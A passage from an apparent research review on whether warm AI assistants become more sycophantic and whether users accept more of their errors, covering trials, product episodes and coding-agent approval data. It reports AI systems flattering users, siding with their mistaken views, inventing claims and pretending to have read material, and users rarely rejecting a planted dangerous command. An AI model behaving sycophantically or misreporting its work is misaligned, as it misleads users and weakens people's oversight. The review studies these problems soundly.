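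OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases.

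Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off already affects real products, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on accuracy, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the friendlier manner contributed. The account does support a common cause for warmth and sycophancy. People tend to reward responses that please them, so a model trained on their approval may become both warmer and more sycophantic even if neither quality produces the other. Approval ratings also cannot reveal the problem, because they come from the users being flattered.

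### Training for both warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could reward a model for warmth and accuracy together, or train it on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work.

Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from material resembling the tests and made two versions of it. In the first, every response was warm. The second gave direct answers to questions in mathematics, logic and law, firm corrections to mistaken claims, professional responses to medical and safety questions, and warm responses only to people seeking emotional support.

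With this better-matched material, even uniform warmth did little damage to factual accuracy. Average scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by about half a point after uniformly warm training and by about 2 points after training with varied tones. Uniform warmth did more damage on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Scores on that test fell by 9 to 23 points in the three models. With varied tones, they fell by 6 and 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

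Some of this success is less impressive than it looks. The training material contained practice questions for several of the tests, including MedQA, and there was no version with an unchanged tone for comparison. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so changes of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. Varying the tone also made the models less empathetic overall than making every response warm. All the resulting models still sided with the user's opinion at least 90% of the time.

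Rewarding a model for both warmth and accuracy is difficult because its accuracy has to be checked. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded a small model mainly for empathy, with some credit for responses that an AI judge considered accurate and clear. The judge had no correct answers to compare them with. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 on the five-point scale, while scores for general knowledge and honesty each fell by about 6 points. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a judge's impression of accuracy is a poor substitute for known answers.

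Companies have reported mixed results with their own assistants. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal, adding phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI's announcement called the changes subtle and gave no figures, so it shows at most that a model can be made slightly warmer without becoming more sycophantic.

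In a post about protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy in its Claude models. It had newer models continue old conversations, some of which may already have included sycophantic replies from Claude, and measured how often they changed course appropriately. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Yet both models were far less sycophantic than their predecessor, Opus 4.1, in long simulated conversations that started afresh. A friendlier model may avoid sycophancy well enough in a new conversation but be less likely to correct it in one that has already gone wrong.

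Anthropic's later work targeted the situations that produce sycophancy and did not change the model's general tone. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back. Anthropic therefore created artificial relationship conversations with frequent pushback, had the model write two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's principles for its behaviour.

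The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic says it changed many things between the two versions and cannot tell how much this training contributed. It also did not report whether people found Opus 4.7 less warm, so the model could be less sycophantic partly because it is less friendly. To show that a method preserves both warmth and accuracy, a developer would have to publish users' ratings of warmth and the model's error rates, including on questions where the user has suggested a wrong answer.

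## Do the effects of warmth change over weeks of use?

Over weeks of use, a warm assistant loses much of its appeal compared with a cool one, while people's attachment to it grows slightly. The best evidence is a four-week trial with about 2,000 people, which measured how they felt about an AI and whether they said they used its advice. The trial did not measure whether they believed the AI's mistakes, so it is unknown whether people also come to accept more of a warm assistant's wrong answers.

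### What could grow and what could fade

Yazan and colleagues measured agreement over six questions in one sitting. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year may become attached to it and lose the habit of checking its answers. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds and could ask an AI. From the first round to the third, the share who watched the relevant part of the video without asking the AI fell by 10% for short videos and 6% for long ones. The share who asked the AI without watching that part rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones.

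Other effects could fade, because a friendly manner may charm people mainly while it is new. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the social chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. Over time, they found it less attractive as a companion and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much more limited than today's language models, so its novelty may have worn off faster.

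People might also learn from an assistant's errors. In the video experiment, they checked the AI's answer against a short video 15.7% of the time when the AI was deceptive and 7.9% when it was helpful, which suggests some noticed that something was wrong. But they usually didn't check even when the AI was deceptive, and practice with an AI does not necessarily teach people to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected specific false beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability to spot new falsehoods unaided.

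### The longer trials

Five large randomised trials followed people beyond a single day, but only one varied something close to warmth. That trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how much an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and MIT, varied ChatGPT's voice and the topic of conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, varied how much the AI knew about each person. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security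 Institute, gave people one conversation and asked weeks later what they had done about the advice.

| Trial | People | Length | Closest measure to over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks, every weekday | Self-reported use of the AI's advice |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks, every day | Emotional dependence and problematic use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks, 12 sessions | Intention to act on the AI's advice |
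| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days, every day | Number of impossible suggestions accepted, tested once |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One session, follow-up after two to three weeks | Self-reported following of advice |

Longer studies have addressed other questions. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month randomised trial testing whether virtual agents can give people useful social support for exercise. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and they had chosen how much to use the chatbots, so the link may not be causal.

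### Liking fades while attachment grows

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an additional list, called a steering vector, which made the model more relationship-seeking when they added it and more distant when they subtracted it. At full strength (+1), the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed personal experiences and expressed interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. The other versions had strengths of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Steering was harder to override than written instructions. For example, when simulated users asked a steered model to act more like a close friend, its manner hardly changed.

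Participants, who were broadly representative of British adults, talked to one version for five to ten minutes each weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated government policy. After the first conversation, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cool ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by roughly 3 points and ratings of the cool versions had risen by slightly more. People found the warm and cool versions about equally helpful throughout.

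If acceptance of wrong answers followed the same course, single-session experiments would exaggerate the benefit of a cooler tone. Suppose users at first accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from a warm assistant and 30 from a cool one, and a month later they accept 37 and 34. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 3, mainly because users of the cool assistant have become less careful. Familiarity could explain their change, though it might look like the deference to an objective machine that the displacement claim predicts. The trial did not test whether any of this happens.

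Attachment changed differently from liking. Averaged over the month, people using the warm versions were 6.0 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and felt 10.3 points better understood. This sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. But people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was steeper with the warmer versions.

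Sadness at stopping rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependency. They estimate that the warm versions produced one more such case for every 23 people than the cool versions did. This falls short of showing addiction. The classification depended on whether each person's trend went up or down, and the rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when the trial was about to end. People may be sad to finish something they have done every day for a month without being dependent on it.

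An accompanying trial suggests that repeated use matters. In it, 1,506 other people talked to the AI in only one session. A month later, those who had used a warm version were not significantly more interested in AI companionship than those who had used a cool one. Among people who used the AI regularly for four weeks, the difference was 5.8 points. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, but a single-session experiment could easily miss such an effect.

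Warmth had a smaller effect on reliance. Participants rated how much they wished they could consult the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice that week. Warmth raised the combined score by 2.7 points, which was only just statistically significant. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it about three times as much, by 8.6 points, and this effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

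Even the small effect of warmth may not come from tone alone. In tests of the model, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than participants experienced. Some people may have relied more on the warm versions because those versions agreed with them more. The reliance score also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Kirk and colleagues also had the AI try to influence people's moral judgments and charitable donations, but they left those results for a separate paper.

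### Was the coldest version best?

Liking, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. Making a very effusive assistant moderately warm could therefore increase attachment to it. The median model released in 2025 had a strength of about +0.28, close to the peak, so making a typical assistant cooler should reduce attachment.

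Warm versions of the AI left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation than cool versions did, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. The average difference in emotional health between the two versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and there was no significant difference in loneliness and social connection.

At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for each of the other versions. Perhaps it replied too coldly to a polite goodbye. This is a reason not to make an assistant as cold as possible, but we can't tell from it whether users of the coldest version were more careful with its advice.

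### Preference, dependence and advice

The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT provides limited evidence about warmth. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, using text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. They discussed set personal topics, set non-personal topics or anything they liked. In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned voice and topic had no significant effects on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonelier people used it more.

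In a second analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that topic did affect whom people wanted to talk to. Overall, the share of people willing to choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month. It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could discuss anything, but barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics (20.2% to 19.0%).

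The groups started further apart than random assignment would normally leave them. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, so differences in who remained may partly explain this. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found a clear effect of topic. They also found that people whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. Validation may make AI more appealing, but people who already wanted emotional support may also have drawn more validation from the AI.

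Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of bad advice. In their three-week trial, people discussed something unwise they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. A sycophantic AI supported their views, a challenging one questioned them and a neutral one presented several perspectives. All three had the same instructions about tone.

Users of the sycophantic AI had stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the other two. These intentions didn't increase over the three weeks, and the only session-level measure that did was how well people felt the AI understood them. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic AI also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from close friends or family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted.

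In this trial, repeated use made the AI seem more understanding without making people more ready to follow its advice. But no one judged whether each piece of advice was right, and people who intend to follow advice don't always do it. The trial also did not completely separate sycophancy from warmth. The researchers made the neutral AI by removing validating and affirming phrases, which probably made it sound less friendly too.

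The trial by Akbulut and colleagues was the only one of the five that directly tested over-reliance. People sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. In some groups, the AI could draw on earlier conversations or on a questionnaire about the user. After the last session, all participants listed new uses for a household object while the AI offered suggestions, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Personalisation did not significantly change how many impossible suggestions people accepted.

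This test took place only once, so it cannot show whether people had become less careful during the week, but there are signs that they might have. They felt closer to the AI with each session, rated it as more competent and said they were more likely to take its advice, whether or not it was personalised. These self-reported changes are small, and part of the increase may be justified if people had found the earlier advice useful. Still, perceived competence rose without any change in the AI's manner, so removing warmth may not stop it rising.

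Even one conversation can affect what people say they do weeks later. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o reported following its advice. They were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences. Most of the advice seemed safe, and a filter removed anything potentially harmful, so this is evidence that people relied on the AI, but not that they relied on it too much. The researchers did not vary warmth, but in an exploratory analysis, people whose AI flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. These people may also have differed from other users in other ways.

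Limited evidence also suggests that warmth could help people act on good advice. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared exercise-coaching chatbots over repeated conversations. The more empathetic version tended to do better on step counts and on people's intention to follow its suggestions, although people hardly seemed to notice the difference in empathy. Making a coach less warm might therefore lead people to accept fewer of its errors but also to walk less.

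### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users found the new model colder. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that they complained it had forgotten their rapport, and that some said OpenAI had killed a model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October it promised a version with a personality more like the one people had liked. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again in early 2026, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

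Some of these people were clearly attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that 402 (27%) expressed a personal bond with the model. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a collection of comments from just after the switch, a Japanese user compared the old model to a close friend and described crying all morning. These reactions fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt more attached to a warm AI without finding it more helpful.

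The posts cannot show how common such attachment was, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to join a campaign against it. They also cannot show that tone was the main cause. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access to it without notice, and others objected to having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied a much larger set of posts, found that people also discussed weaker capabilities, trust in OpenAI and users' rights. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* disputes that the later models were less empathetic.

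The episode provides even less evidence about reliance, since the posts do not record how many errors the same people accepted from each model. In one complaint paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a user reported that GPT-5 had made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read a story. The user caught these errors, perhaps only because they concerned the user's own work. GPT-5 may have made more mistakes than GPT-4o on that task, or the user may have looked harder for them after coming to dislike the new model. Other users may have missed GPT-4o's company while still checking anything important it told them.

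## How far does this evidence apply to today's leading assistants?

The evidence on warmth applies only loosely to the leading assistants of late 2026. They make fewer mistakes than the chatbots in most experiments, people use them for much longer, and many now carry out tasks as well as answering questions. People probably accept a larger share of such an assistant's errors than the experiments suggest, though it makes fewer of them. It is less certain how far warmth increases that share, because the studies closest to current use did not vary how warm the assistant was.

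### Tests of relevance

Six questions help to judge whether a finding carries over to a current assistant:

- Which model did people use? Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, began with GPT-4.5 and had to switch to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model.
- How often was it wrong? People who keep running into errors have a reason to be careful.
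- Could people check? Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, whereas Yazan and colleagues let them use any source.
- What did a mistake cost? A wrong answer in a quiz costs little or nothing, while a lawyer who files an invented citation may face sanctions.
- How long did people use it? Yazan and colleagues' participants answered six questions. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.
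- Did it answer or act? An agent such as Claude Code can edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom users give it, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test of whether people would stop a dangerous command.

| Study | Model | How often wrong | Could people check? | Cost of a mistake | Length of contact | Answered or acted |
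|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Statistical formula | Most forecasts somewhat off | Some saw the true answers afterwards | Small bonus | One session | Answered |
| Zhou and colleagues (trivia game) | Opening phrases only | Answers hidden | Only later | Points, no money | One session | Answered |
| Yazan and colleagues (quiz) | GPT-4.1 | Half | Yes, any source | A quiz answer | Six questions | Answered |
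| Cheng and colleagues (two styles) | One written reply | Good or bad advice, at random | No factual answer | None, imagined conflict | One reply | Answered |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Not measured | Not measured | None set | Four weeks | Answered |
| Trial of 44 doctors | ChatGPT-4o | Half the cases, in one group | Yes, usual resources | None, written cases | 75 minutes | Answered |
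| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Many planted errors | Yes, web search | Pay, if careless | About 90 minutes | Answered |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Never, half or always | No | None | Five short chats | Answered |
| Anthropic (planted command) | Claude Code | One dangerous request | By reading it | None, test environment | One session | Acted |
| Anthropic (usage data) | Claude Code | Not measured | Yes, by testing code | Real projects | Up to hundreds of sessions | Acted |

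The studies that varied warmth or something close to it had low stakes, and none involved an agent. Anthropic's studies used an agent but didn't compare it with a warmer version.

A model's age matters less when researchers fixed its answers in advance. If Yazan and colleagues had given a newer model the same six answers, the experiment would have been nearly the same. Age matters much more in the research on training models for warmth, which measured accuracy. All five models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested date from 2024.

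### Why people may miss rare errors

In many experiments, half the answers are wrong. Leading assistants make far fewer errors on everyday questions, and the remaining errors are often harder to spot. Research on vigilance (sustained watching for rare events) predicts that people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and that this share will grow as a session goes on.

Even a user whose attention never lapsed would do this. In signal detection theory, if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion for accepting an answer is:

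c = ln(share of answers wrong / share of answers right) / d′

A person who is good at spotting errors might have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. When half the answers are wrong, her best criterion is 0, and she accepts 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones. When only 2% are wrong, her best criterion falls to about −1.95, and she accepts nearly all the right answers and 83% of the wrong ones. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed, but she now needs much stronger signs of an error before she doubts an answer. She still accepts fewer errors overall, with the number falling from about eight in every 100 questions to fewer than two.

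Most people are probably less perceptive than this. Sensitivity was only about 0.6 in Shaw and Nave's experiment, and a user with that sensitivity would do best to accept nearly every answer from an assistant that is right on 98 of 100 questions. Experiments in which the AI is often wrong therefore probably understate the share of a leading assistant's errors that people accept, while greatly overstating the number they accept.

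This evidence may also overstate the benefit of a cooler tone. Yazan and colleagues estimated that warmth doubles the odds that users accept an assistant's error. If users accept 40% of a neutral assistant's errors, doubling the odds raises that share to about 57%. If they already accept 90%, the share rises only to about 95%. This assumes that warmth changes the odds by the same factor when errors are rare, which an experiment would have to confirm.

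The closest evidence on rare errors comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Code, which can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

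Those numbers fit the prediction, but they don't show that rarity was the cause, because no group saw dangerous commands often. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who had already dealt with 50 requests may just have been people who click quickly. The testers were not working on their own code, and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic published the test to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

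### Advisers who are always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to an adviser with a very bad record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

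This table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in all of these groups.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure at first, learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure at first, did not learn them | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct at first, learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
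| Confident and correct at first, did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who were not told the correct answers followed an adviser that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, not a statistically significant difference). If four errors in a row did not make them warier, one error among hundreds of good answers is unlikely to do so.

The third row is more relevant to a leading assistant. These people had been, on average, 95% confident in a correct answer. Two-thirds gave it up when an adviser they knew to be reliable argued against it, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback on the adviser's record. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made a good adviser's error more persuasive. People who have used an accurate assistant for months and often confirmed that it was right may be in much the same position.

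In the last experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and nobody was told which. All participants learned the correct answers. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. The advice itself differed, so this gap may not reflect algorithm appreciation, even though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 realised that it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. The human advisers had to defend answers they often knew little about, and made false statements in 35% of conversations even when arguing for the truth.

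The participants who had a human adviser offer a better clue to the effect of the source. About half of them thought they were talking to an AI, and this half was not significantly more or less likely to be persuaded than the rest. This agrees with the experiments in which an AI label made little difference to how much the same words influenced people.

Flattery did seem to matter, since the odds that a person would end up agreeing with an AI adviser were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else that accompanied it may have persuaded people. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet after four correct answers it still persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation. An assistant can evidently be very persuasive with little flattery, but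 the two models faced different participants, so the comparison cannot show how much influence flattery added.

These advisers were told to be as persuasive as possible and were allowed to make things up, whereas an ordinary assistant usually errs by accident and may admit a mistake when challenged. Participants also earned nothing for accuracy. Both conditions probably made people easier to persuade than they would be in ordinary use.

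### Errors in more realistic tasks

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbots that give people false information, focusing on those that companies, hospitals and other organisations provide. It finds few studies of such chatbots in real use. Most of the 18 studies it compares relied on errors that researchers had planted or selected, and it describes the errors as naturally occurring in only one.

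In that study, 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their ordinary resources. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. So most of the failures arose somewhere in the exchange between person and model, not from people believing a model's mistakes. Counting the wrong answers people accept would miss these failures, and a current assistant's high score on a medical test doesn't show that its users will reach the right conclusion.

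The review separates three things that experiments often fail to distinguish: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly every study measured reliance, but few measured suspicion directly. This matters because chatbot users are usually trying to finish a task and seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. If such warnings have any effect, people are probably less alert to errors in ordinary use than in experiments.

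In one study in the review, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin mixed false answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz and varied how polite the chatbot was. Their title, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, points in the opposite direction from Yazan and colleagues' result. A formal assistant can be polite without being warm, but the finding is a reason not to treat every pleasant feature of an assistant as a risk.

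High stakes do not prevent over-reliance either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Lawyers have strong reasons to check their citations and can look up the sources. But the database leaves out errors that were caught before filing, so we can't tell from it how often lawyers catch them.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues was in some ways more realistic than a quiz alone. People had 15 minutes for each task, such as summarising a 700-word article or planning a trip to Copenhagen, and could use a search engine. The signs of over-reliance varied with the task. For example, people who read carefully at the start tended to over-rely less when summarising and trip planning, but the experiment did not find this pattern in the quiz. A company that used such signs to detect over-reliance would need to test them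 separately for each kind of work.

Liu and colleagues also instructed the chatbot to defend its planted errors, which helps explain why some people accepted an error even after asking a follow-up question. A current assistant might correct itself when asked, so the experiment may understate how useful this kind of checking is.

### Reliance on coding agents

People who rely on an AI agent can let it act without reading what it is about to do. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Every action was approved automatically in about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

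Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so they still supervise it but in a different way. The figures are consistent with this, but they could have other causes. Experienced users may take on harder projects that need more guidance. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be due only to people finding the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

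More interruptions may not mean that users catch more errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The data do not show how many harmful or mistaken actions users did not interrupt.

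Users seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. According to Anthropic's later figures, they approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. A plan also gives people something to disagree with before any work begins, whereas permission requests may arrive dozens of times a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them.

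Approvals and interruptions are only part of how developers supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that supervision begins when developers configure the agent and plan the task, and continues as they verify the results. Verification can be weak. *From Delegation to Action Approval* describes a study in which developers found unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

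People approve nearly all of Claude Code's requests to run a command, even though these requests have little social warmth. This doesn't support the displacement claim, because users might approve just as many requests from a chattier Claude Code. Code is also unusually easy to check, since a developer can run it and see whether it works. Users of an agent that books medical appointments or moves money would have fewer chances to notice a mistake in time.

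### Can simulated users replace people?

Models change faster than researchers can recruit participants, so it would be useful if language models could stand in for users. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this with Zhou and colleagues' trivia game. They had several open models decide whether to rely on the agent's hidden answers.

Some simulated users behaved quite unlike people. When the agent sounded confident, people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, but one version of Qwen did so only 0% to 30% of the time. When the agent sounded very unsure, people relied on it 6% to 15% of the time, while Phi 3.5 did so 66% to 93%. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

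A simulation could get the overall level wrong and still be useful if it predicted the differences between conditions. Mistral Small's average error on differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, was 8.3 points, larger than the 4.6-point error from predicting no differences at all. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

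These were fairly old open models, and stronger ones may do better. But newer models can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to people. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight rated human experts higher on average, much as people had in research by Castelo and colleagues.

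The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had them bet $100 on one of the two. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, often even when the expert had been right more often. Researchers who relied on these models' ratings would have predicted algorithm aversion, while those who relied on their bets would have predicted appreciation. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, which inspired the bets, people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing its results.

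When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, the average difference in trust ratings had almost disappeared. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger source, and any remaining preference for algorithms was slightly stronger in their ratings than in their bets. Models that reason better may be worse stand-ins for people, who often fail to choose the source with the better record.

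For now, simulated users are therefore a poor way to measure the effect of warmth. Friendly greetings raised people's reliance by 1.7 points in the original trivia game, about a fifth of Mistral Small's average error on differences between subjects. A simulation that inaccurate could easily miss the effect or get its direction wrong.

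## What can designers change besides warmth?

Designers can change how readily an assistant agrees with its users, how confident it sounds, whether it claims to have feelings, and how easily people can check its answers. The case for changing agreement and confidence is stronger than the case for reducing warmth, and links to sources have better support than general warnings. Several other measures reduce over-reliance partly by making people accept fewer answers overall, including correct ones.

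### The choices inside a persona

Companies usually bundle several behaviors into one persona. A "friendly" assistant might praise the question, endorse the user's opinion, sound sure of its answer and say it enjoys the conversation. Someone who switches to a "professional" version changes all of these at once and can't tell which one mattered.

The evidence on friendliness supports toning down effusive praise but not making an assistant cold. Warmth's effect on whether people accept wrong answers is uncertain and may be small, and moderate warmth need not reduce accuracy much. A designer who changes only the tone can expect a small improvement at best.

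*Agreement with the user* deserves more attention. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI's endorsement swayed people regardless of its tone. Developers can test how readily a model agrees with users without recruiting participants. They can ask it the same factual question several times, state a different belief each time, and count how often the answer changes.

*Expressed confidence* also affected people far more than greetings did in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues. An assistant that sounded unsure of everything would therefore reduce over-reliance, but people would also reject many of its right answers. An assistant that sounded more confident when it was more likely to be right would be more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.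 However, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's uncertainty is still difficult to compute reliably.

The evidence on an assistant's *claims to have feelings or a relationship with the user* concerns attachment more than errors. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were sadder to leave the warm versions than the cool ones, but the versions also differed in other ways, so the trial can't show how much the claims contributed. Dropping the claims would make an assistant more honest and might limit attachment. There is little reason to expect that it would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, since people who credited ChatGPT with more feeling took its advice slightly less often in the study by Colombatto and colleagues.

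The remaining choice is whether and how to *prompt people to check*. Researchers have tested this directly, with mixed results.

### Making people think before they accept

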